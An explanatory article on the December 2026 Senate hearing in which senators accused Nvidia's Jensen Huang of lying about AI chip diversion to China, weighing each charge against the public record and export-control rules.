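# Senators' accusations that Nvidia's Jensen Huang misled investors and lied to the public about China (December 2026)

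## The hearing of 3 December 2026 and what led to it

Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, testified under oath before the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The senators wanted to know how Nvidia's most advanced chips reach China, where US law restricts their sale, and what Huang knew about a Singapore customer that American investigators suspect of sending them there. Members of both parties attacked his honesty. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, went furthest and said he had lied to the public and to his investors. Huang answered that his statements were truthful and Nvidia had complied with the rules. As of 4 December, no court or agency had found that he committed fraud, perjury or an export violation.

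Much of the dispute is about how much a chip company knows, or ought to know, about its chips after it sells them. That depends on who buys them and from whom.

### What Nvidia sells, and who ends up with it

Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in 1993 to make graphics chips for computer games. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does a very large number of calculations at the same time, which AI also needs. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the company began moving its investment towards AI after 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what photographs show. Ten years later OpenAI launched ChatGPT on Nvidia chips. Demand has exceeded supply ever since. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, and the special memory they need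 is also scarce. Buyers who are legally barred from getting the chips therefore have good reason to pay a middleman.

Nvidia rarely deals directly with the people who use its chips. Contract factories make the chips to Nvidia's designs. Computer makers then combine them with memory, storage and networking equipment to build data centre servers. Cloud companies buy the servers and rent out computing time on them. The end user, the person or organisation that operates the chips, may be a customer of the cloud company, several sales removed from Nvidia and in a different country from the server.

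A lawfully sold chip can be diverted at any of these steps, meaning that a reseller or cloud company passes the server containing it on to a buyer or country that the rules forbid. Doing this deliberately and hiding it, for instance with false paperwork or a shell company, is smuggling. A Chinese company can also use the chips without moving them, by renting time on a server in Malaysia or Singapore and logging in from China.

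Huang's testimony fits this chain. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that he told the committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He also maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls. Both claims can be true, because the smuggled product may be a finished computer that another company assembled and a third sold. Whether both are true depends on what Nvidia knew about its customers.

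The customer at the centre of that question is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out access to Nvidia GPUs and once bought them in large numbers. US authorities have been investigating it since 2024 over the suspected diversion of GPUs to China, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The woman with whom Huang had an undisclosed relationship is a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed says that it cooperated with US inspections and that it has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

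### Why the US restricts the chips

Export controls are US rules that forbid sending listed technology to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues them. Since October 2022 they have covered advanced AI chips bound for China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the ability of companies headquartered in China to obtain the computing power for frontier AI models, which have both military and civilian uses. The same GPU can train a shopping assistant or a system for picking targets, so the controls depend on how powerful a chip is, where it is going and who will use it.

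The rules have tightened over the long run, but not steadily. After the first restrictions, Nvidia offered China less powerful chips designed to stay within the limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The deal did not include Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that lets officials judge licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

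With rules that change this often, any claim that Nvidia kept or broke them needs a date attached.

The newest rule, which covers remote access, came out during the scandal and took effect on 19 November 2026, two weeks before the hearing. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau, wherever that data centre is. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that buyers should not be able to get around the limits on physical shipments by renting computers in third countries.

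Lawyers still disagree about whether some of the conduct that angered the senators was legal before the rule. Press accounts describe the rule as closing a loophole, which would suggest that the rentals had been legal, but Morrison Foerster note that the rule's text contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely.

### From a declined invitation to a sworn hearing

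Congress was asking Huang about China before anyone reported his relationship with the Megaspeed executive. The main events of 2026 ran as follows.

- 8 June: Warren announced that Huang had declined her invitation to testify at a public hearing on AI on 11 June. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026) gives her reply: if he had time for "a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago" and a trip to meet President Xi Jinping, he could find time for Congress. The trip was Trump's state visit to China in May, which Huang had joined. Her invitation had named export-control law and Nvidia's business in China as subjects on which he could speak.

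- 29 October: *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese executive linked to Megaspeed, Alice Huang, had been passing information to Beijing, with Jensen Huang as the target. The two are not related. The newspaper had first connected them publicly a year earlier, in October 2025, when it also disclosed the federal investigation of Megaspeed.

- 8 November: Nvidia's board said it had opened an investigation after Huang acknowledged an extramarital affair. *The New York Times* reported the same day that he had told the board he had been intimate with the executive whom US intelligence suspected. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had suffered. China's foreign ministry rejected the spying allegations the next day as baseless, and Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 8%, a loss of around $300 billion in market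 value according to AFP's *AI and spies* (2026).

- 12 November: Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over for the time being, and the director Harvey Jones became Nvidia's first board chairman. The shares dropped more than 10% before the market opened, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reported. An investor who sues over Huang's statements would have to tie a loss to the exposure of a falsehood, and the bad news of these days was of several kinds at once.

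- 13 November: Lawmakers summoned Huang to answer questions in early December, both in public and behind closed doors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for failing to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, a step that he said other departments had supported "for months".

- 23 November: The board reinstated Huang by a unanimous vote. NVIDIA said that the directors were satisfied with his candour and that, after "input from senior levels of the United States government", they saw no national security risk in his return. The independent directors' investigation continues. The company also set up a board committee on national security and export control and began looking for a chief compliance officer. At about the same time the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its blacklist.

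- 1 December: Huang answered questions from House lawmakers for more than 11 hours in a closed session, also under oath. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, appeared the next day.

- 3 December: Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

The espionage story explains why Congress moved so quickly in November, but it does little to show whether Huang told the truth about chips. Mollman (2026), in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China*, cautioned early in the affair that no public evidence showed Huang knowingly acting for Chinese interests, or knowing of any intelligence role that Alice Huang may have had. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and denies giving away secrets. His critics' case about Nvidia's China business does not depend on resolving these questions, and Warren had begun making it five months earlier.

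The affair raises the question of what the government knew. ABC News' *Timeline of the stunning fall of powerful Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), citing unnamed officials and other sources, reports that Trump received intelligence about the relationship in the autumn of 2025 and again on 12 May 2026, shortly before Huang joined him on the visit to China. Between the two briefings, Trump decided to allow H200 sales. The dates alone do not show that the intelligence and the decision were connected.

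The chairmen and senior Democrats of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned Huang in the House interview. For three days, the public knew the interview mainly through Huang's critics. On the evening of the interview, the Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority published the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a political and selective list that stresses what he could not recall and how often he referred questions to Teter. The complete transcript appeared only on 4 December, after the Senate hearing, with the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

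### The committee and the oath

The Senate's rules make the panel, formally the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, responsible for export controls, including those on AI chips. Tim Scott, a Republican from South Carolina, chairs it. Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, is its ranking member, the leader of the committee's minority party. The majority largely controls a committee's hearings and its subpoenas, the orders that compel a witness to appear, so in June Warren could ask Huang to come, but he was free to decline.

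The hearing was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls". Scott promised a search for facts, "not a witch hunt", and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records. He listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access among the committee's concerns. Warren said the main questions were not "about who Mr. Huang slept with" but about how he had put profit ahead of national security and why the government had let him. She was criticizing the Trump administration as well as Nvidia, while Scott's opening statement did not criticize the administration. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) is machine-generated and carries a warning about errors, so any argument over Huang's exact wording has to rely on the video.

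Huang testified under oath. A witness who knowingly says something false under oath, on a point that matters to the inquiry, risks prosecution for perjury. Most of the remarks that senators now dispute are older, and Huang made them in public as a chief executive, without an oath. Those remarks cannot be perjury even if they were false, though securities law may apply if they misled investors. His testimony on 1 and 3 December, by contrast, was sworn, and it gave lawmakers two accounts to compare with each other and with Teter's. The House committee had already said that Huang and his general counsel appeared to contradict each other on several issues, according to *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026).

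A Senate committee can gather testimony and documents, write legislation, and ask the Justice Department to consider a prosecution, though the department doesn't have to act on the request. Unlike a trial, a congressional hearing has no judge and ends without a verdict. The senators asking the questions are not under oath, and the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over what they say there, so a senator can call a witness a liar without having to prove it.

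The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, wants it to subpoena members of Nvidia's board as well.

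## Which senators accused Huang, and of what

Wang's article in *Time* described a "bipartisan grilling", and the summary above it said that senators had accused Huang of "misleading investors and outright lying to the public". Warren said he had lied to both investors and the public. The other senators whom reporters quoted mostly made different accusations, and several objected to his silence or his judgement. *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) quotes his answer: "I made statements that were truthful." That responds to the charge of lying, but truthful statements can still mislead, and the answer doesn't address the complaints about his silence or judgement.

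Four accusations need to be kept separate. Lying means saying something one knows is false. Misleading means leaving a false impression, which a speaker can do with true words. Concealing means withholding what others had a right to know. The fourth accusation, poor judgement, need not involve any falsehood.

Suppose a chief executive says that his staff visited a customer's warehouse and found every chip there. If he knows that nobody went, he is lying. If they went but never saw the customer's second warehouse, his statement may give listeners a false impression even though it is true. If he knows about the second warehouse and doesn't mention it when his board asks about the customer, he is concealing it. If it never occurred to him to ask whether there was one, he may be careless, but he hasn't lied. Investors can sue for fraud over a lie or a half-truth if they can prove the other parts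 of the case, but carelessness in running a company isn't fraud.

The records of what the senators said vary in quality. Warren's office issued the full text of her opening remarks, *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026), and Scott's opening remarks are in Hendrix's automatic transcript. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, from the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), covers the questioning hour by hour, but its editor shortened long statements and, for the first two hours, left out senators who had let Huang talk at length. *‘You Sold Out Your Country’* (Badash, 2026) collects quotations from broadcast clips. Raw Story's *Huang snaps at GOP senator as she grills him* (2026) includes much of Katie Britt's exchange with Huang. Huang's prepared answers are in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026).

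| Senator | Words at the hearing | Charge | Huang's answer | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Warren, Democrat | "repeatedly lied to the American people" | Lying | His statements were truthful | Warren; Bell |
| Ruben Gallego, Democrat | "You sold us out just to keep that stock market high" | Putting the share price before the country | He recalled no warning about Alice Huang | Decoding Fox News |
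| Chris Van Hollen, Democrat | Asked if he stood by "normal and not unusual" | Misleading and concealing, by implication | "I did not share" the sexual relationship | Decoding Fox News |
| Tim Scott, Republican | "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew" | A warning against concealing | Nvidia would cooperate with any inquiry into Megaspeed | Hendrix; Huang |
| Pete Ricketts, Republican | "I don't believe a single word that you say" | Lack of credibility | He "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board | Badash; Mollman and Feldman |
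| John Kennedy, Republican | "That didn't raise any red flags?" | Poor judgement, or feigned ignorance | He did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips | Badash; Huang |
| Katie Britt, Republican | "totally unacceptable" | Poor judgement | Sales to China only if the US government allows them | Raw Story |

### Warren's opening statement

Warren said Huang had lied to the public and to his investors to justify selling chips to China, and that he had "perhaps lied" to government regulators. She then named four subjects.

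- **China's military.** Huang had insisted, she said, that Americans need not worry about China's military getting Nvidia's chips. Meanwhile Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to Chinese military companies. Huang's written testimony says that the US government sets the policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully".

- **Smuggling.** By her account he denied that there was any evidence of chip smuggling when *The New York Times* had already put it on its front page. Huang told the committee that he now believes smuggling is happening, but that to his belief Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

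- **Megaspeed.** He had said that he "counted every one" of the company's chips. Warren replied that he must have counted with his eyes closed, since the chips were reportedly turning up in a data centre project in Shanghai. Huang said that Nvidia had compared what it found on site visits with what it had shipped, and had found no evidence to support the claims. He added that Nvidia was still learning about Megaspeed's affiliates.

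- **Alice Huang.** Warren said that he had lied about his affair with "a suspected Chinese spy". He acknowledged that he had not disclosed the relationship, and said he did not believe that she was an intelligence asset.

Her claim about intent makes this a charge of lying rather than carelessness. She said Huang was not "some bumbling fool" and that the lies were "part of a deliberate strategy" that let him make billions by selling to front companies for China. Her statement cited press reports about where the chips had gone, but no document or witness showing what Huang knew when he spoke. What he knew is the central question on the first three subjects. On the fourth, he obviously knew about his own affair, so the dispute is over what he said about it, to whom, and what he owed them.

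Warren mentioned investors only once. She did not say which of the four statements Huang had made to them, when they heard it or what it cost them. Shareholders can hear remarks made to the press too, so the omission doesn't refute the charge. But she did not lay out a fraud case, and an opening statement of a few minutes was a poor place to make one.

Warren also said that the Commerce Department had cleared Nvidia's exports and "reportedly muzzled investigators" looking into Megaspeed, and that Huang had lobbied successfully against export provisions in last year's defence bill. She asked whether money explained the administration's inaction, listing $1 million for President Trump's inauguration, another $1 million to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago, and Nvidia's pledge of $25 million for the White House ballroom.

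When Van Hollen later raised the price of the dinner, Huang disputed it. He said that he had been in Florida to receive an award and that Trump invited him after hearing he was there. "I did not pay $1 million for dinner", he said, but he believed Nvidia had given $1 million to the inaugural fund.

Warren repeated the accusation of lying during her own questioning. Before the hearing, she had told reporters that possible criminal conduct would be an important part of the investigation.

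### Gallego, Van Hollen and the other Democrats

Gallego, from Arizona, was the other senator who brought up Nvidia's share price, though he wasn't accusing Jensen Huang of deceiving shareholders. He said that spies influence their targets as well as gather information, and that Jensen Huang had been seeing Alice Huang while lobbying for looser export controls. He then quoted Jensen Huang, who had said on a quarterly earnings call with investors and analysts on 28 May 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". Gallego asked whether anyone had suggested to Jensen Huang by then that Alice Huang might be connected with Chinese intelligence.

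"No, sir," Huang said. When Gallego asked more broadly, Huang answered, "Not that I recall." He said he first learned of the suspicion from a recent story in *The New York Times*.

Gallego called that "astounding" and reminded Huang that he was under oath. He said he thought Huang had sold chips to Megaspeed and sold out the country to keep the stock market high, not for love or out of sympathy with the Chinese Communist Party. He softened this almost at once, saying that perhaps Huang hadn't done it on purpose, "but you knew something was going on", according to Decoding Fox News's transcript.

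Gallego's accusation is about Huang's motive, with a strong hint that Huang knew more than he admitted. It differs from Warren's because an executive can put the share price ahead of national security without telling shareholders anything false. Gallego did not say that the price was high because Huang had hidden a risk from the market, which would have made his remark a claim that investors were misled. Nor did he say that Huang's sentence from the earnings call was false. That sentence was an argument about trade policy, and Gallego complained that Huang may have been under someone's influence when he made it.

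Van Hollen, from Maryland, said Huang had described his interactions with Alice Huang in October 2026 as "normal and not unusual", and asked whether that was still his testimony. Huang replied that he had not shared the fact that they had sex, and that his business team had managed the commercial relationship throughout. Huang could call the October remark accurate if it was about business dealings. Van Hollen objected that listeners who knew about the affair would have heard it very differently, which amounts to a charge of misleading and concealing, though he used neither word. His larger theme was political, and he said the "heart of this case" was Huang's "cozy, back scratching relationship" with Trump.

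The Democrats also wanted to know whether Huang had kept the relationship from the government. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada had asked about his national security clearance, and Gallego returned to the subject. He understood Huang to have said that his lawyers told him he did not need to disclose the affair. Huang first answered that the lawyers had thought disclosure unnecessary, then that they had advised him "the forms were filled out properly". Gallego warned him that the coming change of leadership would bring "a lot more subpoena power". Badash explains that he meant the Democrats' takeover of Congress.

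Andy Kim of New Jersey asked how Nvidia oversees companies that rent out its chips, possibly to users linked to China's military. "Obviously they're not my customers," Huang said of the end users, and he called knowing who they are "a real problem for the world, for us". Mollman and Feldman, who report the exchange, do not say that Kim accused Huang of a falsehood.

### The Republicans

Scott's warning about a cover-up was conditional. He told Huang that if anyone had put national security at risk, even without meaning to, Huang could join either "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew". He advised Huang to think carefully before answering and said the best defence for an innocent man was "simply the truth". In his first question, Scott noted that Huang had said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. "It is apparent to most of us that it is true," Scott said. He thought Huang was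 at least wrong about Megaspeed, but did not say that Huang had known he was wrong. Huang responded with his admission about smuggling.

Ricketts of Nebraska went further than any other Republican in the exchanges that reporters quoted. He told Huang, "You don't have credibility here," and then said he believed nothing Huang said. Taken literally, that accuses a sworn witness of lying, but Ricketts identified no specific false statement that could be checked. He also questioned whether Huang had misled Nvidia's board about his affairs. Directors work for the shareholders, so deceiving the board could also hurt investors, but that is different from making false statements to the market.

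Kennedy, from Louisiana, found it hard to believe that anyone could have missed the warning signs. He said that a much younger businesswoman was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's technology at a 75% profit margin for the seller, that she was using it in data centres whose main customers were on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, and that she was sleeping with the chief executive. *Congress Clearly Frustrated as Embattled Nvidia Chief Plays Dumb* (Dupré, 2026) quotes his next question: "You want us to believe you're this naive?" He also asked whether Huang thought that Elvis was still alive, or that people could land on the Sun at night.

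Kennedy left open whether Huang was pretending not to know, which would be dishonest, or had really failed to notice, which would be terrible judgement. Huang's account is closer to the second. Dupré reports that Huang consistently denied explicit knowledge of any wrongdoing by Megaspeed or its affiliates, or of links between Alice Huang and Chinese intelligence.

Britt, from Alabama, attacked a position that Huang held openly. He said Nvidia should be permitted to sell its product to China only if the US government made that its policy. She asked what he believed, and what he argued for when he met the country's leaders. He said that "previous-generation technologies" should be able to compete around the world. She took this as a yes, but he said it was more nuanced than that. Britt said she was "struggling" with the idea that someone could accept that China was a security risk, believe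 that his product might decide a nation's security, and still want it to reach an adversary. She called that "totally unacceptable".

She also asked Huang about remote access. Austin (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang Snipes at GOP Senator* that he called China's ability to use Nvidia chips remotely more a "feature" of US policy than a "loophole". BIS had begun requiring licences for some of that business two weeks earlier. Huang told her that changing the policy would bring both benefits and "dis-benefits", and that decoupling from China would concede "40, 50, 60 percent of the world" to it.

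Britt suggested that arrogance explained Huang's mistakes better than naivety did, though the word "arrogance" comes from Mollman and Feldman's paraphrase of her. Her remark was a harsh judgment of his character, but he had told her what he wanted to sell and on what condition, and she was condemning him for wanting to sell it. Huang replied that he was taking steps to address the concerns.

Jim Banks of Indiana objected to Nvidia's lobbying against the GAIN Act, a proposal to give American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. *Congress Roasts Jensen Huang* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary very hostile to Huang, reports that Banks made his feelings about the campaign "very clear". Such lobbying is legal, and the complaint does not depend on Huang having said anything untrue.

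### How far the attack was bipartisan

Scott said there was bipartisan agreement, with senators "of one mind" on national security and respect for the law. The questioning supports him at least on national security. Members of both parties wanted to stop the chips from reaching China, and members of both doubted Huang's claim of ignorance.

The evidence that senators of both parties accused Huang of misleading investors is much weaker. Scott did not mention investors in his opening statement. Ricketts, Kennedy and Britt attacked Huang's credibility and judgement, but did not mention investors in the exchanges quoted here from the press and the edited transcripts. A Republican may have mentioned them in passing during more than three hours of testimony, especially as the edited transcripts leave some senators out. In the available quotations, though, only Warren accuses Huang of lying to investors,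 and the closest another senator comes to supporting her is Gallego's remark about the stock market.

*Time*'s summary may have been too early and too broad. Wang's article went online at noon in Washington, while the hearing was still under way. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* instead distinguished between some lawmakers who "bluntly accused" Huang of lying about chip sales in China and others who questioned his relationship with Alice Huang. The CBS summary does not mention investors.

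Republicans were divided over both Huang and the administration. Thom Tillis of North Carolina spent the first half of his time praising Huang, according to Decoding Fox News. *Thom Tillis and Bernie Moreno Duke It Out During Hearing* (Leeman, 2026) reports that Tillis also wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick subpoenaed, and that the hearing ended with him and another Republican, Bernie Moreno of Ohio, arguing over it. Warren had put Trump and Lutnick at the centre of her case, and Republicans who agreed with her about the chips had obvious reasons not to support that part of it.

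Huang conceded some of the criticism, saying "I fell short of the standards expected of everyone at Nvidia" and taking "full responsibility for these mistakes" (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). The apology appears to concern his personal conduct. Together with his admission that he had not volunteered his affairs to the board, it supports much of the criticism of his judgement and some of the criticism that he concealed things, but not the accusation that he lied.

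### Nvidia, the White House and Trump

Nvidia defended Huang after the hearing, saying in a statement quoted by Mollman and Feldman that he had made clear its "compliance with export control laws" and the new measures it was taking to strengthen its safeguards. In the quoted passages, the company did not answer Warren's charge about Huang's earlier public remarks. Showing compliance would not settle that dispute, because a company can follow the export rules while its chief executive misleads people about where its products end up.

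White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton defended the administration, telling *Newsweek* it had been "very consistent" in holding that America's most advanced chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies". He did not vouch for Huang's honesty in the quoted comments. An unnamed Justice Department official told the magazine the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. This helps Huang, but it is not a formal decision to close a case.

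Trump was much warmer toward Huang. He wrote on Truth Social that the investigation of Nvidia and its leadership should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that if it found nothing important, Huang must be free to continue the work Trump said he did better than anyone in the world. He called Huang the "Babe Ruth" of the chip industry, after the baseball star, in a passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Trump Crashes Out After Senators Grill Jensen Huang*. Talking Points Memo reports that Trump's two posts also mocked senators who had taken part, and that he wrote both after the hearing. PBS News reports that he commented while it was still going on.

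Trump praised Huang emphatically, but his support for leaving Huang in the job depended on what investigators found. Trump was also not impartial. Huang told the senators that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence from the company, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about his return. Talking Points Memo reports that Trump, members of his family and others in his administration have personal investments in Nvidia.

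## The statement that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion

Smuggling is the easiest to check of the four subjects on which Warren accused Huang of lying, because the accusation rests on one sentence he said to a reporter on a known date. That sentence was wrong, or at least much too strong. Whether it was a lie depends on what Huang knew and believed that day, which his sworn answers in December 2026 don't establish.

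### Taipei, May 2025

Huang spoke to Bloomberg News on 17 May 2025 while he was in Taipei for Computex, Taiwan's annual computer trade show. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025) reports that he expressed confidence in Nvidia's trade partners. Fortune carried the same story and included the statement that senators have quoted ever since: "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion."

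Huang gave two reasons for his statement. First, he said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody was going to put one in a pocket or a backpack. Grace Blackwell was then Nvidia's newest flagship line, sold as complete systems with as many as 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Second, he said that Nvidia's customers know diversion is forbidden and want to keep buying from Nvidia, so they monitor themselves closely.

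The argument from weight is poor because it only rules out carrying the equipment in a suitcase. Data centre equipment is always heavy, and a smuggler with false paperwork can use the same freight companies as honest buyers. The hardware site Wccftech also objected at the time that Grace Blackwell systems were not the only products worth smuggling. The H100 and H200, older Nvidia chips that figure in one of the later prosecutions, go into much smaller servers. Even the heavy systems may have reached China eventually. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) mentions reports that a server with 72 Blackwell chips, built by the computer maker Gigabyte, had turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Those reports weaken Huang's reasoning, but they appeared about eighteen months after the interview and so are not evidence that he was dishonest in it.

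The remark was also politically useful because it supported Trump's recent decision to cancel the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was meant to stop chips sold to other countries from ending up in China, and would have been unnecessary if nobody was diverting them. Huang called the cancellation "a great reversal of a wrong policy" in a question-and-answer session with journalists at the same trade show, transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*. He also complained about the cost of writing off Nvidia's stock of H20s, the weaker chip it had designed for China, and compared the write-off to the size of many semiconductor companies. He therefore had a strong commercial reason to play down diversion, which could equally have led him to lie or to believe what suited him.

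### The letter of March 2026

Warren first raised the remark formally on 23 March 2026, when she and Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that they asked him to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled American officials and influenced their decision to let Nvidia send AI chips to China.

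In the letter, the people supposedly misled are the officials who granted the licences. Reuters' account of the letter doesn't include the accusation Warren made in December, that Huang lied to investors. Warren also later stated as fact what the letter had put as a question. But Banks signed the letter, so at least one Republican had doubts about the remark well before the scandal over Alice Huang.

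The senators wrote a few days after the Justice Department had charged three men tied to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker and Nvidia customer, with smuggling AI servers to China. One of the three, a co-founder of the company, had been photographed near Huang at an Nvidia conference the week before. The photograph shows that the two moved in the same business circles, as would be expected of a large customer and its supplier.

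According to Reuters, the letter cites two remarks Huang made to reporters in 2025, the one about evidence and the one about customers monitoring themselves. Wccftech had printed both in May 2025 as parts of the same Bloomberg interview, so the letter's case against him relies on a single conversation.

Huang has since testified that he knew of evidence of diversion by early 2026. If he repeated the statement after that, his own testimony would be strong evidence that he knew it was false. His critics describe such denials as a habit. TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, as saying that Huang had finally given up a "longstanding argument that chip smuggling is 'fake news'". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) also describes an assurance that he had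 cultivated for years.

Evidence that Huang habitually made this claim doesn't show when he made it, though. When Warren wrote to Nvidia on 1 June 2026, her press release referred to its "recent public statements" about diversion, but the sentence it quoted was from Taipei, more than a year earlier. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, which had every reason to use a later example if it had one, also cited one from 2025. On this evidence, the accusation has to be judged by what Huang knew in May 2025.

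### Warren's cross-examination

Before Warren began her questions on 3 December, Huang had already conceded to Scott that he believed smuggling was happening. In the fuller answer that Decoding Fox News transcribed, he blamed leaks further along the supply chain. He said it was his "understanding now" that Nvidia's own compliance was not enough and that it needed to help the government protect the whole chain.

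He had made a similar admission to the House two days earlier. The House Select Committee on the CCP published an excerpt in which, by its account, he accepted the need to combat smuggling and the need for strong licensing rules. None of this shows that he held this view in May 2025. He told Scott what he believed at the time of the hearing, and the word "now" suggests his view had changed.

In a short extract posted by the journalist Rupar (2026), Warren reminds Huang that he is under oath and asks whether an earlier statement of his was true. He begins his answer with "Megaspeed". She interrupts to say it is an easy yes or no, and he replies, "I made statements that were truthful." She then asks whether he is testifying that he "knew every chip was not getting diverted to China".

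Rupar's text begins with her question and does not identify the statement, which could be either the sentence from Taipei or Huang's claim to have counted Megaspeed's chips.

*Warren Tells Huang 'You Lied to the Public'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to his investors when he claimed, in her words, "rock-solid, absolute no evidence of any chip diversion". She told him it was already front-page news at the time that Nvidia's advanced chips were going to China, and "there is no way that you didn't know that". Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not convinced the company that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Warren said he should face prosecution "to the full extent of the law" if investigators proved crimes.

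Warren's question about every chip went further than anything Huang had said in Taipei. Saying there is no evidence of diversion is not the same as claiming to know that it never happens. Huang had good reason not to answer yes, because nobody can know where every one of a company's chips is.

A bigger problem is that Huang defended a much smaller claim in the Senate than he had made in Taipei. In Taipei he denied that there was evidence of *any* diversion of AI chips, and the published quotations from that interview don't mention Megaspeed. In the Senate he claimed only that Nvidia had not been persuaded about one customer. Even if that is true, it doesn't address chips that reached China through anyone else.

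He also did not say that the sentence had been correct. A statement that is "not a lie" could still be an honest mistake, and "I made statements that were truthful" does not specify which ones. On 1 December, House members had asked him many times whether he stood by his earlier remarks. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he would not answer and pointed instead to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures.

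### What was already public

Warren's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.
2. Evidence of diversion was public by then.
3. Huang knew about that evidence.
4. So he lied.

Nobody disputes that Huang said this, but there is some room for argument about which chips he meant. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’* took him to mean Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and his mention of two-ton systems immediately afterwards supports that. Those systems were new, so smugglers had had less time to get hold of them, and the narrower claim may well have been true. But he said "any AI chip", which a listener without a special interest in Nvidia's product range would have taken to cover all of its AI chips. In his reported answers, Huang has not said that he meant only the newest ones.

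For public evidence, Warren relies on a front-page story in *The New York Times*. She did not date it in her opening statement, but the newspaper had published an investigation in August 2024 in which Chinese traders told reporters they were selling or transporting banned Nvidia chips. In late February 2025, less than three months before the interview, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up. A Singaporean minister said a few days later that the servers might contain Nvidia chips.

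Other examples were weaker. In 2023, Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people over an attempt to smuggle 70 high-end "computer display cards" along with 617 pounds of lobsters. TechSpot reports that the AI company Anthropic cited this case while arguing with Nvidia over export policy. Anthropic also cited a woman whom Chinese customs had caught with 202 processors under a false pregnant belly. Intel made those processors, so the case isn't evidence that Nvidia's AI chips were reaching China. The display cards are only slightly better evidence, since smugglers also carry ordinary computer parts to avoid tax.

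Warren is right on this point, even without the lobster example. Traders' admissions that they sold banned chips are evidence of diversion, and so is a criminal case, even before a court has decided it. It was wrong to say in May 2025 that there was no evidence, though someone could reasonably have thought then that the trade was small or that journalists had exaggerated it.

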